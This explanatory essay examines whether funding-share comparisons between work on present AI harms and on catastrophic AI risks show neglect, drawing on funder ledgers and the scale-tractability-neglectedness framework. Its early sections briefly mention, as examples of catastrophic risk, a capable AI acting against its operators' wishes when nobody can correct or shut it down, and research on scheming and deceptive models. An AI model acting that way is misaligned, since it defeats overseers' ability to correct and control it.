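# What funding-share comparisons can and cannot show about the neglect of AI risks

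## What does it mean to call an AI risk neglected?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause some harms and may one day cause much larger ones. Governments, companies and charitable donors fund work on both, and people who care about one kind of risk often compare its budget with the other's. A common argument is that work with a small share of the money is neglected, so someone should give it more. A funding share is the money spent on one group of risks divided by the money spent on all the groups compared. The share only describes budgets, whereas the advice to give more is a claim about what more money would achieve. Whether the share supports that advice depends on what "neglected" means.

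### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and injury to users. Some face-analysis software, for example, makes far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. An algorithm used in American health care referred Black patients for extra help less often than equally sick white patients. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites both among the documented harms of AI to Black people.

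Catastrophic risks are possible AI-caused harms on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. For example, a model might give someone the help they need to build a biological weapon, or a highly capable system might act against its operators' wishes when nobody can correct it or shut it down.

Two research communities have formed around these concerns. The AI ethics community works mostly on present harms. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to older work on the ethics of engineering and computing, and name bias, transparency, power and inequality among its main subjects. The AI safety community focuses more on catastrophic risks. It began with a few small institutes and private donors in the 2000s, and later drew much of its money and many of its members from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much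 good as possible with limited resources. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the two literatures and finds that fairness, labour conditions and the environment are much more prominent in ethics papers, and that most methods for examining the inner workings of models appear only in safety papers.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed inside one community. The labels "ethics money" and "safety money" fit the risks only loosely, though this separation makes it easy to treat them as rival budgets. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, found that work under the name of AI safety addresses a wide range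 of risks, many of them far from existential. When Silva sorted 2,182 safety papers by topic, only 28 dealt mainly with controlling uncooperative systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. That count is narrow, since a tool for reading a model's internal workings might also expose a deceptive model. Even so, money given to "AI safety" does not necessarily go toward preventing catastrophe.

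Advocates on each side point to how few resources their risks receive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses a slang term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster, makes this argument about catastrophic risks. It notes that spending on AI safety is close to zero as a percentage of world output and tiny beside the AI industry's own research budget, and it calls the underinvestment "colossal". It also estimates how much consumption people should be willing to give up every year for a guaranteed good outcome, and so compares actual spending with what the danger would justify. But the estimate assumes that the money would buy safety, and separate evidence is needed to show whether another million dollars of research would lower the risk, and by how much.

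Critics of the safety community argue that a preoccupation with unlikely but enormous disasters draws talent, money and attention away from harms that people already suffer, and that marginalised groups are hurt most. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. It adds a causal claim to the comparison of budgets. Present harms could have a small share of funding because money was diverted from them, but also because new donors funded work on disasters with money they would never have given to anything else.

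### Three meanings of neglect

Sometimes "neglected" means that a problem receives few resources in absolute terms. If only ten people in the world work on a problem, it is neglected in this sense, however large or small it is.

"Neglected" can also mean that a problem receives few resources for its size. *Strategic Cause Selection*, a statement of method by the large American grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives an example from medicine. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis does, yet cancer research receives around 100 times as much money each year. Tuberculosis research still receives about $800 million a year, so it looks neglected only when funding is compared with deaths. It receives about a twelfth as much money per death as cancer research does.

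Finally, people call a problem neglected when they mean that work on it has a high marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average good done by all dollars so far. A donor who wants to do the most good needs to know the marginal return above all. Total spending, and spending relative to the problem's size, matter to that donor only as far as they help predict it.

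A risk can be neglected in one of these senses but not in another. For example, suppose faulty software wrongly cuts off some people's welfare benefits, scammers use AI to steal from others, and each victim loses about the same amount.

| | Faulty benefits software | AI-assisted scams |
|---|---|---|
| Spending each year | $10 million | $100 million |
| People harmed each year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
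| Spending per person harmed | $1,000 | $100 |
| People protected by the next $1 million | 500 | 200 |

Work on the benefits software gets a tenth as much money as work against the scams, so the software is the neglected problem in absolute terms. But the scams are neglected relative to their size, because work against them gets a tenth as much money per victim. Even so, the next million dollars does more good if it goes to the software, perhaps because auditors know which faults to fix, while banks have already installed all the cheap defences against scams.

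Now suppose that an engineer invents a better scam filter, so that the next million dollars spent on fighting scams would protect 5,000 people. The marginal return is now higher for scams, although total spending and the number of victims have not changed. Any two of the three measures can disagree. Michael Wiebe makes the general point in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* (2019) that a problem that already has more money can still offer the higher marginal return if it is important enough or easy enough to solve.

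Some people who call present harms neglected may be making a claim about justice rather than advising donors. On this view, a society owes protection to the people it is harming now, whatever the marginal return. Supporting that claim requires an argument about what the society owes, which a funding share does not provide.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Marginal returns, or how much an added dollar would achieve, are hard to estimate for a problem that few people have tried to solve, so some funders look for clues. The best-known set has three parts. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources, such as a doubling, would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem receives.

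The framework came out of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. In the early 2010s its GiveWell Labs project, which later became Open Philanthropy, set out to choose causes systematically. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* describes the method as combining "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists", and reports that the staff knew of no established philanthropist who chose causes in this explicit way. They looked for underinvestment partly by counting foundations. Of the 82 they examined, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one worked on biological threats and, climate change aside, none worked on any other potential global catastrophe.

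Holden Karnofsky, who led the project, never treated a low count as enough on its own. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013), he was looking for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to their importance and tractability. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), he listed importance, tractability and "crowdedness" as separate criteria. He also warned that a field can be crowded in one respect and empty in another. It may have plenty of academic research but hardly any think-tank work, or a great deal of public attention but little philanthropic money.

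According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's online encyclopedia, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt developed a quantitative version of the framework in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours then adopted this version. It multiplies the three factors to give the good done per extra dollar.

The framework is closely connected to the dispute over AI. As Campos and Schiff recount, Karnofsky also built up Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk from 2016, and the organisation quickly became the main grantmaker for work on extreme AI risks. As a result, many people on the safety side learned to use "neglected" as a technical term about the value of extra resources. In ordinary speech, the word is closer to a complaint that someone has failed in a duty. Some of the disagreement between the communities may come from this difference.

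80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats neglectedness as a clue because people take the best opportunities first, so later money has to go to worse ones. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, and a new donor may find that the cheapest gains are gone. Work on an unexplored problem also produces information, since a problem nobody has tried to solve may turn out to be easier than people think.

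80,000 Hours adds that neglect suggests an opportunity only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons, such as placing little value on those it affects. Sometimes they have a good reason. Few institutes study how to prevent the physical causes of ageing, although ageing causes much of the world's ill health, and one explanation is that many scientists think the problem is very hard. Someone who looked only at the small budget would mistake the scientists' pessimism for a sign of opportunity.

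Neglectedness also depends on how broadly an analyst defines the problem. "Combating malaria" tends to look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an unusually promising part of the larger field. For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises judging scale and neglectedness together, using the same definition of the problem for both. An analyst would break this rule by counting only grants for research on loss of control but comparing them with the damage that every kind of AI catastrophe could do.

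People who use the framework professionally make weaker claims for it than those in the popular argument. In *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, Oehlsen (2024), then managing director of Open Philanthropy, describes the three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone, rather than as goals in themselves. Coefficient Giving reports that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect, but it also funds crowded fields when they are important enough, and over the past decade it has given scale increasing weight relative to the other two factors.

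### Why a share differs from a total

The framework asks how many resources a problem receives. A funding share answers a different question, because it also depends on what everyone else receives. Two invented years make the difference plain:

- Year 1: present harms get $80 million and catastrophic risks get $20 million, so the share for present harms is 80%.
- Year 2: present harms get $120 million and catastrophic risks get $180 million, so the share for present harms is 40%.

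The share of funding going to present harms has halved, while the amount has grown by half. An organisation working on these harms could hire more staff in the second year than in the first, and its next dollar would probably go to a slightly less urgent project than before. If neglectedness is meant to indicate marginal return, it has therefore fallen, even though, judging by the share alone, it would seem to have risen.

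Shares also have to add up to 100%, so if one group's share goes down, the other's must go up. Shares therefore cannot show whether both groups are short of money or both have plenty. Roytburg and Miller note that both communities warn of insufficient investment, and both warnings could be correct however the existing money is divided.

The same pattern has occurred in research output. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI ethics rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, while papers on AI safety rose from 34 to 1,282. Ethics fell from about 90% to 49% of the combined total, even though its output almost quadrupled.

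The choice of comparison changes the direction of the trend as well as its size. As a share of all accepted conference papers, ethics grew slightly, from about 4.6% to 6.0%. Paper counts don't measure funding, and conference papers leave out most of the legal, journalistic and community work on present harms. Still, the counts do not fit a simple story in which safety research drove out ethics research. Silva concludes that ethics grew slowly while safety grew quickly at the same conferences, and that ethics did not retreat into its own specialist conferences. Ethics might have grown faster without the boom in safety research, but testing that would require knowing what the researchers and their funders would otherwise have done.

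## What do the published totals show, and how much depends on what is counted?

There is no official account of what donors spend on AI risks. People who quote a funding share have usually assembled it from grant databases, press releases and funders' plans, and have had to decide what to include. A small ledger can show how much those decisions matter. It covers dedicated philanthropic funding, meaning money donors give expressly for work on AI, and leaves out enforcement agencies' budgets and AI companies' spending on the safety of their own products.

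### Money for catastrophic risks

For catastrophic risks, a good starting point is the November edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public. The bulletin estimates what each of thirteen funders, including Manifund, gave to AI safety in 2025 and will give in 2026. The estimates add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

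| Funder | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's plan |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in old hiring material |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit of funder's plan |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
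| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 | Mixed |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

These totals only roughly measure funding for work on catastrophic risks. Much research labeled AI safety deals with other problems, as Silva's count of conference papers showed, and Manifund mostly sorts money by funder rather than by project.

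The 2026 column is also much less certain than the 2025 one. Among the larger rows, only the Survival and Flourishing Fund's is based on a published list of grants. The donor Jaan Tallinn set up the fund to reduce threats to humanity's survival, and even that fund cut its total by about $1.4 million within weeks of announcing it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company behind ChatGPT, has not published a list of its AI safety grants. Manifund guessed $250 million from the foundation's statements that it was finalising over $130 million in relevant grants and would invest over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year.

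The bulletin lists $40 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but Trace, a grants database that Manifund also runs, lists $25 million for the same fund and year. On Trace's site, Manifund calls such totals best guesses and warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, some of which may be wrong.

More than half of the forecast comes from Coefficient Giving's $1 billion. Manifund describes this as an allocation to "catastrophic risks", so some of it may be for dangers other than AI. The $409 million for 2025 may also include money for other dangers, because it combines $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund with $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks in general. By mid-October 2026, the two funds' public lists showed $287 million in grants for the year. The lists omit some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and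 more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Adding these and $10 million for a new research institute brings the identifiable total to roughly $530 million, a little over half of the $1 billion.

Figures for past years can change too. In late September 2026, the 2025 total for Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants.

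Some of the smaller rows are full-year estimates based on part of a year. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had given about $9.1 million by 1 November, and Manifund scaled this up to $11 million. This method is less reliable when a funder makes a few large grants at irregular times. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated a 2026 total of about $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. The compiler doubled the increase in the lifetime total on Longview's website, which had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The November edition instead uses $200 million, a target that Longview has since removed from its website.

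The same dollar can also appear twice. If Coefficient gives money to BlueDot and BlueDot grants it to a researcher, both organisations report it. In 2025, Coefficient awarded BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, so some of that money may reappear in BlueDot's 2026 row. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is also paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round and part of the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new fund that pools several donors' money.

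Manifund does not remove these overlaps, but expects them to make little difference to the total. A rough check supports this. Removing the overlaps would lower the 2026 total by $97 million, or about 5%, even if they included all the money from Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the small Transformative AI Fund, along with Moskovitz's part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round.

Other gaps make the totals too low. The table has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, which gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months, a period that probably included part of 2025. Manifund also leaves out several funders, including the chip company Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Since some 2025 figures are missing and many 2026 figures are only plans, the apparent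 tripling between the two years is probably exaggerated.

### Money for present harms

The largest recent pledge on the other side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard. In October 2025 they promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation lists five areas for the money: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

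In 2023, before Humanity AI, a group of foundations made a similar pledge of more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. The two pledges were made at different times, so their sum could not be compared with one year of grants.

Humanity AI combines a pooled fund with grants that members make from their own budgets, and MacArthur's announcement does not divide the $500 million between the two. The pooled fund announced its first grants in May 2026, and the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* has the fullest list. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, among them the AI Now Institute, which studies the accountability of AI companies and governments, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil rights online. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project to give communities a say in how AI is used. These grants total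 $8 million, and the fund kept the remaining $10 million for an open call later in the year.

The foundations describe this money slightly differently. Ford counts twelve grantees, apparently the ten organisations and the two partners behind AI Civics. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names only nine of the ten, so the grants it lists add up to $7.5 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* calls the whole sum "new grants", although more than half of it had no recipients yet.

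Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invited applications from 10 September to 21 October for grants of $75,000 to $1 million, for projects lasting up to three years. As of early December, Humanity AI appears not to have named any winners, so a count of grants to named recipients would include only the first $8 million.

A much bigger uncertainty is how much the ten foundations give separately. There seems to be no published total for their own AI grants, inside or outside the $500 million pledge. The ledger also omits foundations that never joined the coalition. It therefore covers many of the main funders of AI safety, but only one group of funders of work on present harms.

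### Promises, approvals and payments

Funders announce money at different stages, and the amounts can differ greatly between stages. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme, which aims to help society withstand the risks of AI. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he mentions plans to put $25 billion into AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead". The foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year.

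Actual payments are much smaller. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing that shows about $41 million in grants for 2025. Someone could truthfully describe the foundation as a donor of $25 billion, $1 billion or a few hundred million, although all these figures include work unrelated to AI risks.

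Humanity AI's figures have a similar range, from $500 million promised to $8 million for named recipients. The coalition had to hire staff for the pooled fund and always planned to make its first grants from it in 2026, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that the foundations are breaking their promise. But comparisons with other funders should use money at the same stage for each, whether promised or assigned to named recipients.

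### The share under different counting rules

If we count $566 million for catastrophic risks and $100 million for present harms, catastrophic risks receive 566/666 of the funding, or about 85%. Choosing other figures from the same ledger gives quite different shares.

| Money for catastrophic risks | Money for present harms | Share for catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| All listed funders in 2025: $566m | One year of the Humanity AI pledge: $100m | 85% |
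| All listed funders in 2026, expected: $1,852m | One year of the pledge: $100m | 95% |
| All listed funders in 2026, expected: $1,852m | Pooled grants announced in May 2026: $18m | 99% |
| Coefficient's publicly listed grants in 2026: $287m | Pooled grants to named recipients: $8m | 97% |
| First round of Lightcone Commons: $45m | Pooled grants announced in May 2026: $18m | 71% |
| All listed funders in 2025 except Coefficient: $157m | One year of the pledge: $100m | 61% |

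The 85% figure compares money that funders had mostly awarded in 2025 with an average year of a pledge that began that October. If the foundations start slowly, as the pooled fund did, the present-harms total includes money that had not yet arrived. But it also leaves out whatever the same foundations, and others, spend on present harms outside the pledge. We don't know the size of either error, so 85% could be too high or too low.

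The 99% figure is less balanced. On one side it counts everything that thirteen funders expect to give in a year, but on the other it counts only the first announcement from one pooled fund and leaves out the ten foundations' separate grants. Applying the same narrow rule to catastrophic risks might mean counting only Lightcone Commons, which is also a new pool of several donors' money. Comparing the two pools gives 71%.

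The 97% figure at least uses listed grants on both sides, but it compares the largest funder of AI safety with a coalition's shared account. None of these calculations gives a definitive funding share. To calculate one, an analyst would need a list of grants from all the main funders on both sides, covering the same year and the same stage of payment.

### How classification moves the money

Even with a complete list of grants, someone would have to decide which grants belong to which risks. The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers preventing engineered pandemics, defending against cyberattacks, keeping AI models under human control, and studying the effects of AI on young people. Manifund counts the foundation's expected $250 million as AI safety money, but research on how chatbots affect children's learning and relationships is mostly about present harms.

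The foundation has not published how it will divide the money. If each area got a quarter, counting the work on young people as spending on present harms would lower the 99% share only to about 96%, but it would raise the total for present harms from $18 million to about $80 million. Cyber-defence is harder to classify, because the same work might protect a hospital from a routine attack and a national power grid from a disastrous one. Counting that quarter as spending on present harms as well would lower the share to about 92%.

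Some AI philanthropy fits neither group. Nearly all of the $41 million that the OpenAI Foundation gave in 2025 went through its People-First AI Fund. The fund's first grants came to $40.5 million for 208 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). The Associated Press (2025) reported that few of these organisations specialised in technology and that recipients could spend the money however they chose. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, October 2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits to explore how AI could help with local services, culture and journalism.

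Manifund reasonably leaves the 2025 grants out of its AI safety total. They also seem to fit poorly under present harms, because helping a charity use AI is different from protecting people against it. Humanity AI's open call excludes projects mainly about AI literacy or adopting AI tools, so much of the People-First money would probably not qualify there. If the grants were still counted under present harms because they support communities that AI will affect, the 85% share would fall to 80%.

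Humanity AI's budget also covers more than present harms. One of its $500,000 grants went to Kinfolk Tech, to "reimagine how people remember through art, technology and collective power". This work may be valuable, but it is not obviously a defence against discrimination or fraud. Some of the coalition's security funding could count as catastrophic-risk money, because its announcement mentions AI's risks to national security. If a fifth of the yearly pledge went to security and an analyst counted all of it this way, the catastrophic-risk share would rise from 85% to 88%. That is probably too generous, since the examples for that area are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. The open call does not cover security.

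Sorting money by funder would miss other exceptions. According to the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, Packard, a founding member of Humanity AI, gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists to reduce risks from AI. Packard filed the 2026 grant under democracy, rights and governance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Packard among the donors to a $10 million research fund that four leading AI companies set up in 2023. Conversely, $8 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations came through a "Fairness Track". Manifund counts all $8 million as AI safety, and the amount is as much as Humanity AI's pooled fund had awarded to named recipients.

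### What survives every count

Catastrophic risks receive more than half of the money under every rule in the table. Missing grants could still reverse this result, but in 2025 work on present harms would need another $466 million, on top of a full year of the Humanity AI pledge, just to match the funding for catastrophic risks. That is more than four and a half times what the ten large foundations behind the pledge have promised to spend in an average year. Their separate grants and those of other foundations may well be substantial, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of that size.

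It is fairly safe to say that catastrophic risks now receive most of the dedicated philanthropic money, but a precise figure such as 85% or 99% is unreliable because it depends as much on the analyst's choices as on the donors'.

Funding for catastrophic risks also comes mostly from one grantmaker, Coefficient, which provided about 72% of the bulletin's total in 2025 and accounts for 54% of the 2026 forecast. The funding share therefore depends heavily on Coefficient's decisions. Without its grants, the share for catastrophic risks in 2025 would have been 61% instead of 85%, even though the budget for work on present harms would have been the same. The earlier *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that the growing prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors.

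## When does lower funding mean a higher return on the next dollar?

In 2025 the funders on Manifund's list gave AI safety more than five times as much as the Humanity AI foundations had promised for an average year. Whether this means the next dollar would do more good if it went to present harms depends on how quickly returns fall as a field receives more money, and on whether the two fields are otherwise alike. The formula that combines scale, tractability and neglectedness makes both conditions explicit.

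### The formula

Suppose a problem receives r dollars a year, and this money solves a fraction p(r) of it. If solving the whole problem is worth I, in units such as people protected, then the spending does I·p(r) of good in total.

The next dollar solves a further fraction p′(r), which is the slope of the curve p at the current level of spending. Its marginal return is therefore I·p′(r). Multiplying and dividing by r turns this into the framework's three factors:

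I · p′(r) = I × [r · p′(r)] × [1/r]

Scale is I. Tractability is r·p′(r), the fraction of the problem solved per proportional increase in spending. If tractability is 0.01, increasing the budget by 1% solves about another 0.01% of the problem. Neglectedness is 1/r, the proportional increase in spending from one more dollar.

Suppose a problem harms a million people, receives $5 million a year and has a tractability of 0.01. The product is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1/5,000,000, or 0.002 people per dollar, so the next $100,000 protects about 200 people. Calculating directly gives the same result, since the slope p′(r) is 0.01/5,000,000, or two billionths of the problem per dollar, which for a million people is 0.002 people per dollar.

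The two r's cancel, so the three factors together contain no more information than I·p′(r). *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the step to multiplying and dividing by the number of dragons in Westeros. In a reply to the essay, one commenter accepts that the algebra is trivial but defends the split as a way to organise estimates. Most people can't guess what another $1,000 of research would achieve, but they may still be able to judge how bad a problem is, look up its budget and ask what doubling that budget would do.

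The essay also notes that tractability is undefined for a problem that has received nothing, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. This rarely matters in practice, because the formula works for small additions to an existing budget and 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem already gets at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

Asking about a doubling also introduces a small error. A commenter on the essay imagines a village where each person has received $2,000 in aid. The first $1,000 added 5 units of wellbeing and the second added 4. A third, fourth and fifth would add 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 15. Doubling the aid to $4,000 would add 5 units, a third of the total. Another $1,000 is half of a doubling, so the framework's estimate of the gain is 15 × 1/3 × 1/2, or 2.5 units. The estimate is below the true gain of 3 because it averages the third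 $1,000 with the less useful fourth.

### How much depends on the returns curve

Two invented fields are equal in scale, but one receives $5 million a year and the other receives $100 million, twenty times as much. In the table, the constant k sets how much progress a given sum buys and is the same for both fields.

| Returns | Fraction solved, p(r) | Slope, p′(r) | Value of the next dollar in the small field, relative to the large one |
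|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | k ln r | k/r | 20 times |
| Square-root | k√r | k/(2√r) | about 4.5 times |
| Linear | kr | k | the same |

Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of the budget solves the same additional fraction of the problem. The small field needs another $5 million to make that progress, while the large one needs another $100 million. Under square-root returns, a field has to spend four times as much to double its progress.

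Under linear returns, each dollar achieves as much as the one before. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on the framework's mathematics, gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount removed. None of these curves can hold at every level of spending, since p(r) cannot go above 1, but each might describe a field over a wide range.

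The formula holds in all three cases. With linear returns, tractability is kr, so it is 20 times higher in the large field, which exactly offsets that field's lower neglectedness. Someone who compares two budgets and assumes equal tractability is therefore assuming logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing.

Professional funders do not always make that assumption. Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that it modelled GiveWell's returns with a curve between the linear and square-root ones, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*. On such a curve, the marginal return at funding level r is proportional to 1/r^η, where η (eta) measures how fast the marginal return falls as funding grows. It is 0 for linear returns, 0.5 for square-root returns and 1 for logarithmic returns. With Open Philanthropy's value of 0.375, a twentyfold funding gap makes the next dollar only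 about three times as valuable in the smaller field.

The value of η also describes the supply of good projects. If η is 1, a funder who halves the standard projects must meet can spend twice as much. If it is 0.375, the same funder can spend more than six times as much, because there are many more projects just below the old standard. GiveWell mostly funds global health, so its curve may not fit work on AI, but it shows that assuming logarithmic returns is a choice.

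The choice of returns curve matters for the 2025 totals. Funding was $566 million for catastrophic risks and $100 million for present harms, a ratio of about 5.7. If the two groups had the same scale and the same k, the next dollar would be 5.7 times as valuable for present harms under logarithmic returns, 2.4 times under square-root returns, 1.9 times on the GiveWell curve, and equally valuable for both under linear returns.

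Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives one reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns. The paper describes a hypothetical research field with many problems of widely varying difficulty. About as many cost between $10,000 and $100,000 to solve as between $100,000 and $1 million, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold increase in total spending adds roughly the same benefit.

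The pattern roughly holds even if researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simple models, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Raising total effort from 200 units to 1,000 cuts the marginal return to about a quarter of its previous level, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would imply. But doubling effort from 1,000 to 2,000 divides the marginal return by only 1.4, not 2, because few problems remain and each gets more attention.

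Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and excludes cases where one discovery is far more valuable than the next best. The argument is therefore weaker for research on controlling highly capable AI than for a mature science, because that research is young and a single discovery could conceivably outweigh the rest.

80,000 Hours thinks returns to whole problem areas most likely diminish logarithmically. But Michael Dickens sees no detectable diminishing returns in work on existential risk, according to the EA Forum's *Diminishing returns*. If Dickens is right, the large budget for catastrophic risks is no reason to expect less from the next dollar spent on them.

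### When tractability differs

So far the two invented fields have had the same k. Suppose k is 0.01 for both, returns are logarithmic and each problem harms a million people. The next $100,000 then protects about 200 people in the small field and 10 in the large one.

Now suppose that the large field has well-tested methods and its k is 0.3. The next $100,000 would protect 300 people there, so the large field offers the better return despite having 20 times the budget. Under logarithmic returns, the large field's k has to be more than 20 times the small field's for this to happen. Under square-root returns, 4.5 times is enough, and under linear returns, any higher k is enough.

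*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives a reason to think that such large differences are uncommon. It assumes that doubling the resources for a typical problem gives a 10% chance of success. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Most problems that people can solve seem easier than that. The essay suggests that with 1,000 times today's resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, doubling its budget would solve it, and such opportunities rarely stay open for long. Most problems should therefore lie within a hundredfold range in tractability.

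Budgets vary far more widely than tractability. 80,000 Hours notes that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming, a ratio of at least 3,000 to 1. If returns are logarithmic and tractability varies by no more than a factor of a hundred, differences in tractability cannot offset a gap that large.

A twentyfold funding gap is much less decisive. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the total scores differ by at least four points, or a hundredfold, and treats a difference of three points or less as closer to a toss-up. A twentyfold funding gap equals about 2.6 points, and the 2025 gap between the two groups of AI risks equals about 1.5. By the standards of an organisation that favours the framework, neither gap is enough for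 a reasonably confident ranking unless the problems also differ in scale or tractability.

### Thresholds and increasing returns

Some projects achieve little until they are complete. *Against neglectedness* mentions vaccines, eliminating an infectious disease, and AI safety research if any remaining flaw in a system's design could lead to disaster. For these problems, early money does not buy the largest gains. A vaccine, for example, protects nobody until it is finished, so the last dollar needed to develop it is as necessary as the first.

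Returns can also increase with funding because starting a field is expensive. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas describes looking into the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes. Apparently nobody was working on these issues, which had seemed an advantage, but it also meant that the first person to do so would have no earlier research to build on. Returns may increase in politics too. *Neglectedness is overrated* argues that each new protester or donor can make a cause more visible and harder for policymakers to ignore, and so attract more support.

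If progress grew with the square of spending, the twentyfold gap would make the next dollar 20 times as valuable in the large field, the opposite of the logarithmic result. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi criticises effective altruist research for assuming diminishing returns and easy early gains, as part of a wider debate about whether the movement neglects reforming large institutions. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue that the movement's methods for assessing charities rely on an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts.

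Defenders of the framework can answer that p(r) may have any shape. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* gives the example of a curve on which returns start to diminish only after a field has paid its set-up costs. This answer keeps the formula valid, but it means that a high return can't be inferred from a small budget alone. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how existing work affects the value of additional work. The EA Forum's encyclopedia explains that their version also covers constant and increasing returns.

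A better defence of the shortcut is that people seldom know where a threshold lies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that solving a problem will take between $4 million and $8 million, and another 10% chance that it will take between $64 million and $128 million. Covering the first range costs an extra $4 million, while covering the second costs an extra $64 million for the same chance of success. If every doubling of spending is equally likely to contain the threshold, expected returns are logarithmic, even though the actual returns will come all at once.

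This defence fails when people know roughly how much money or work success requires. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* calls logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior", an assumption for when one knows little about the problem, and gives COVID-19 vaccines as an exception. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for vaccinating billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have. An essay from the Global Priorities Project describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish the task with less, so logarithmic returns are a poor guide below that point.

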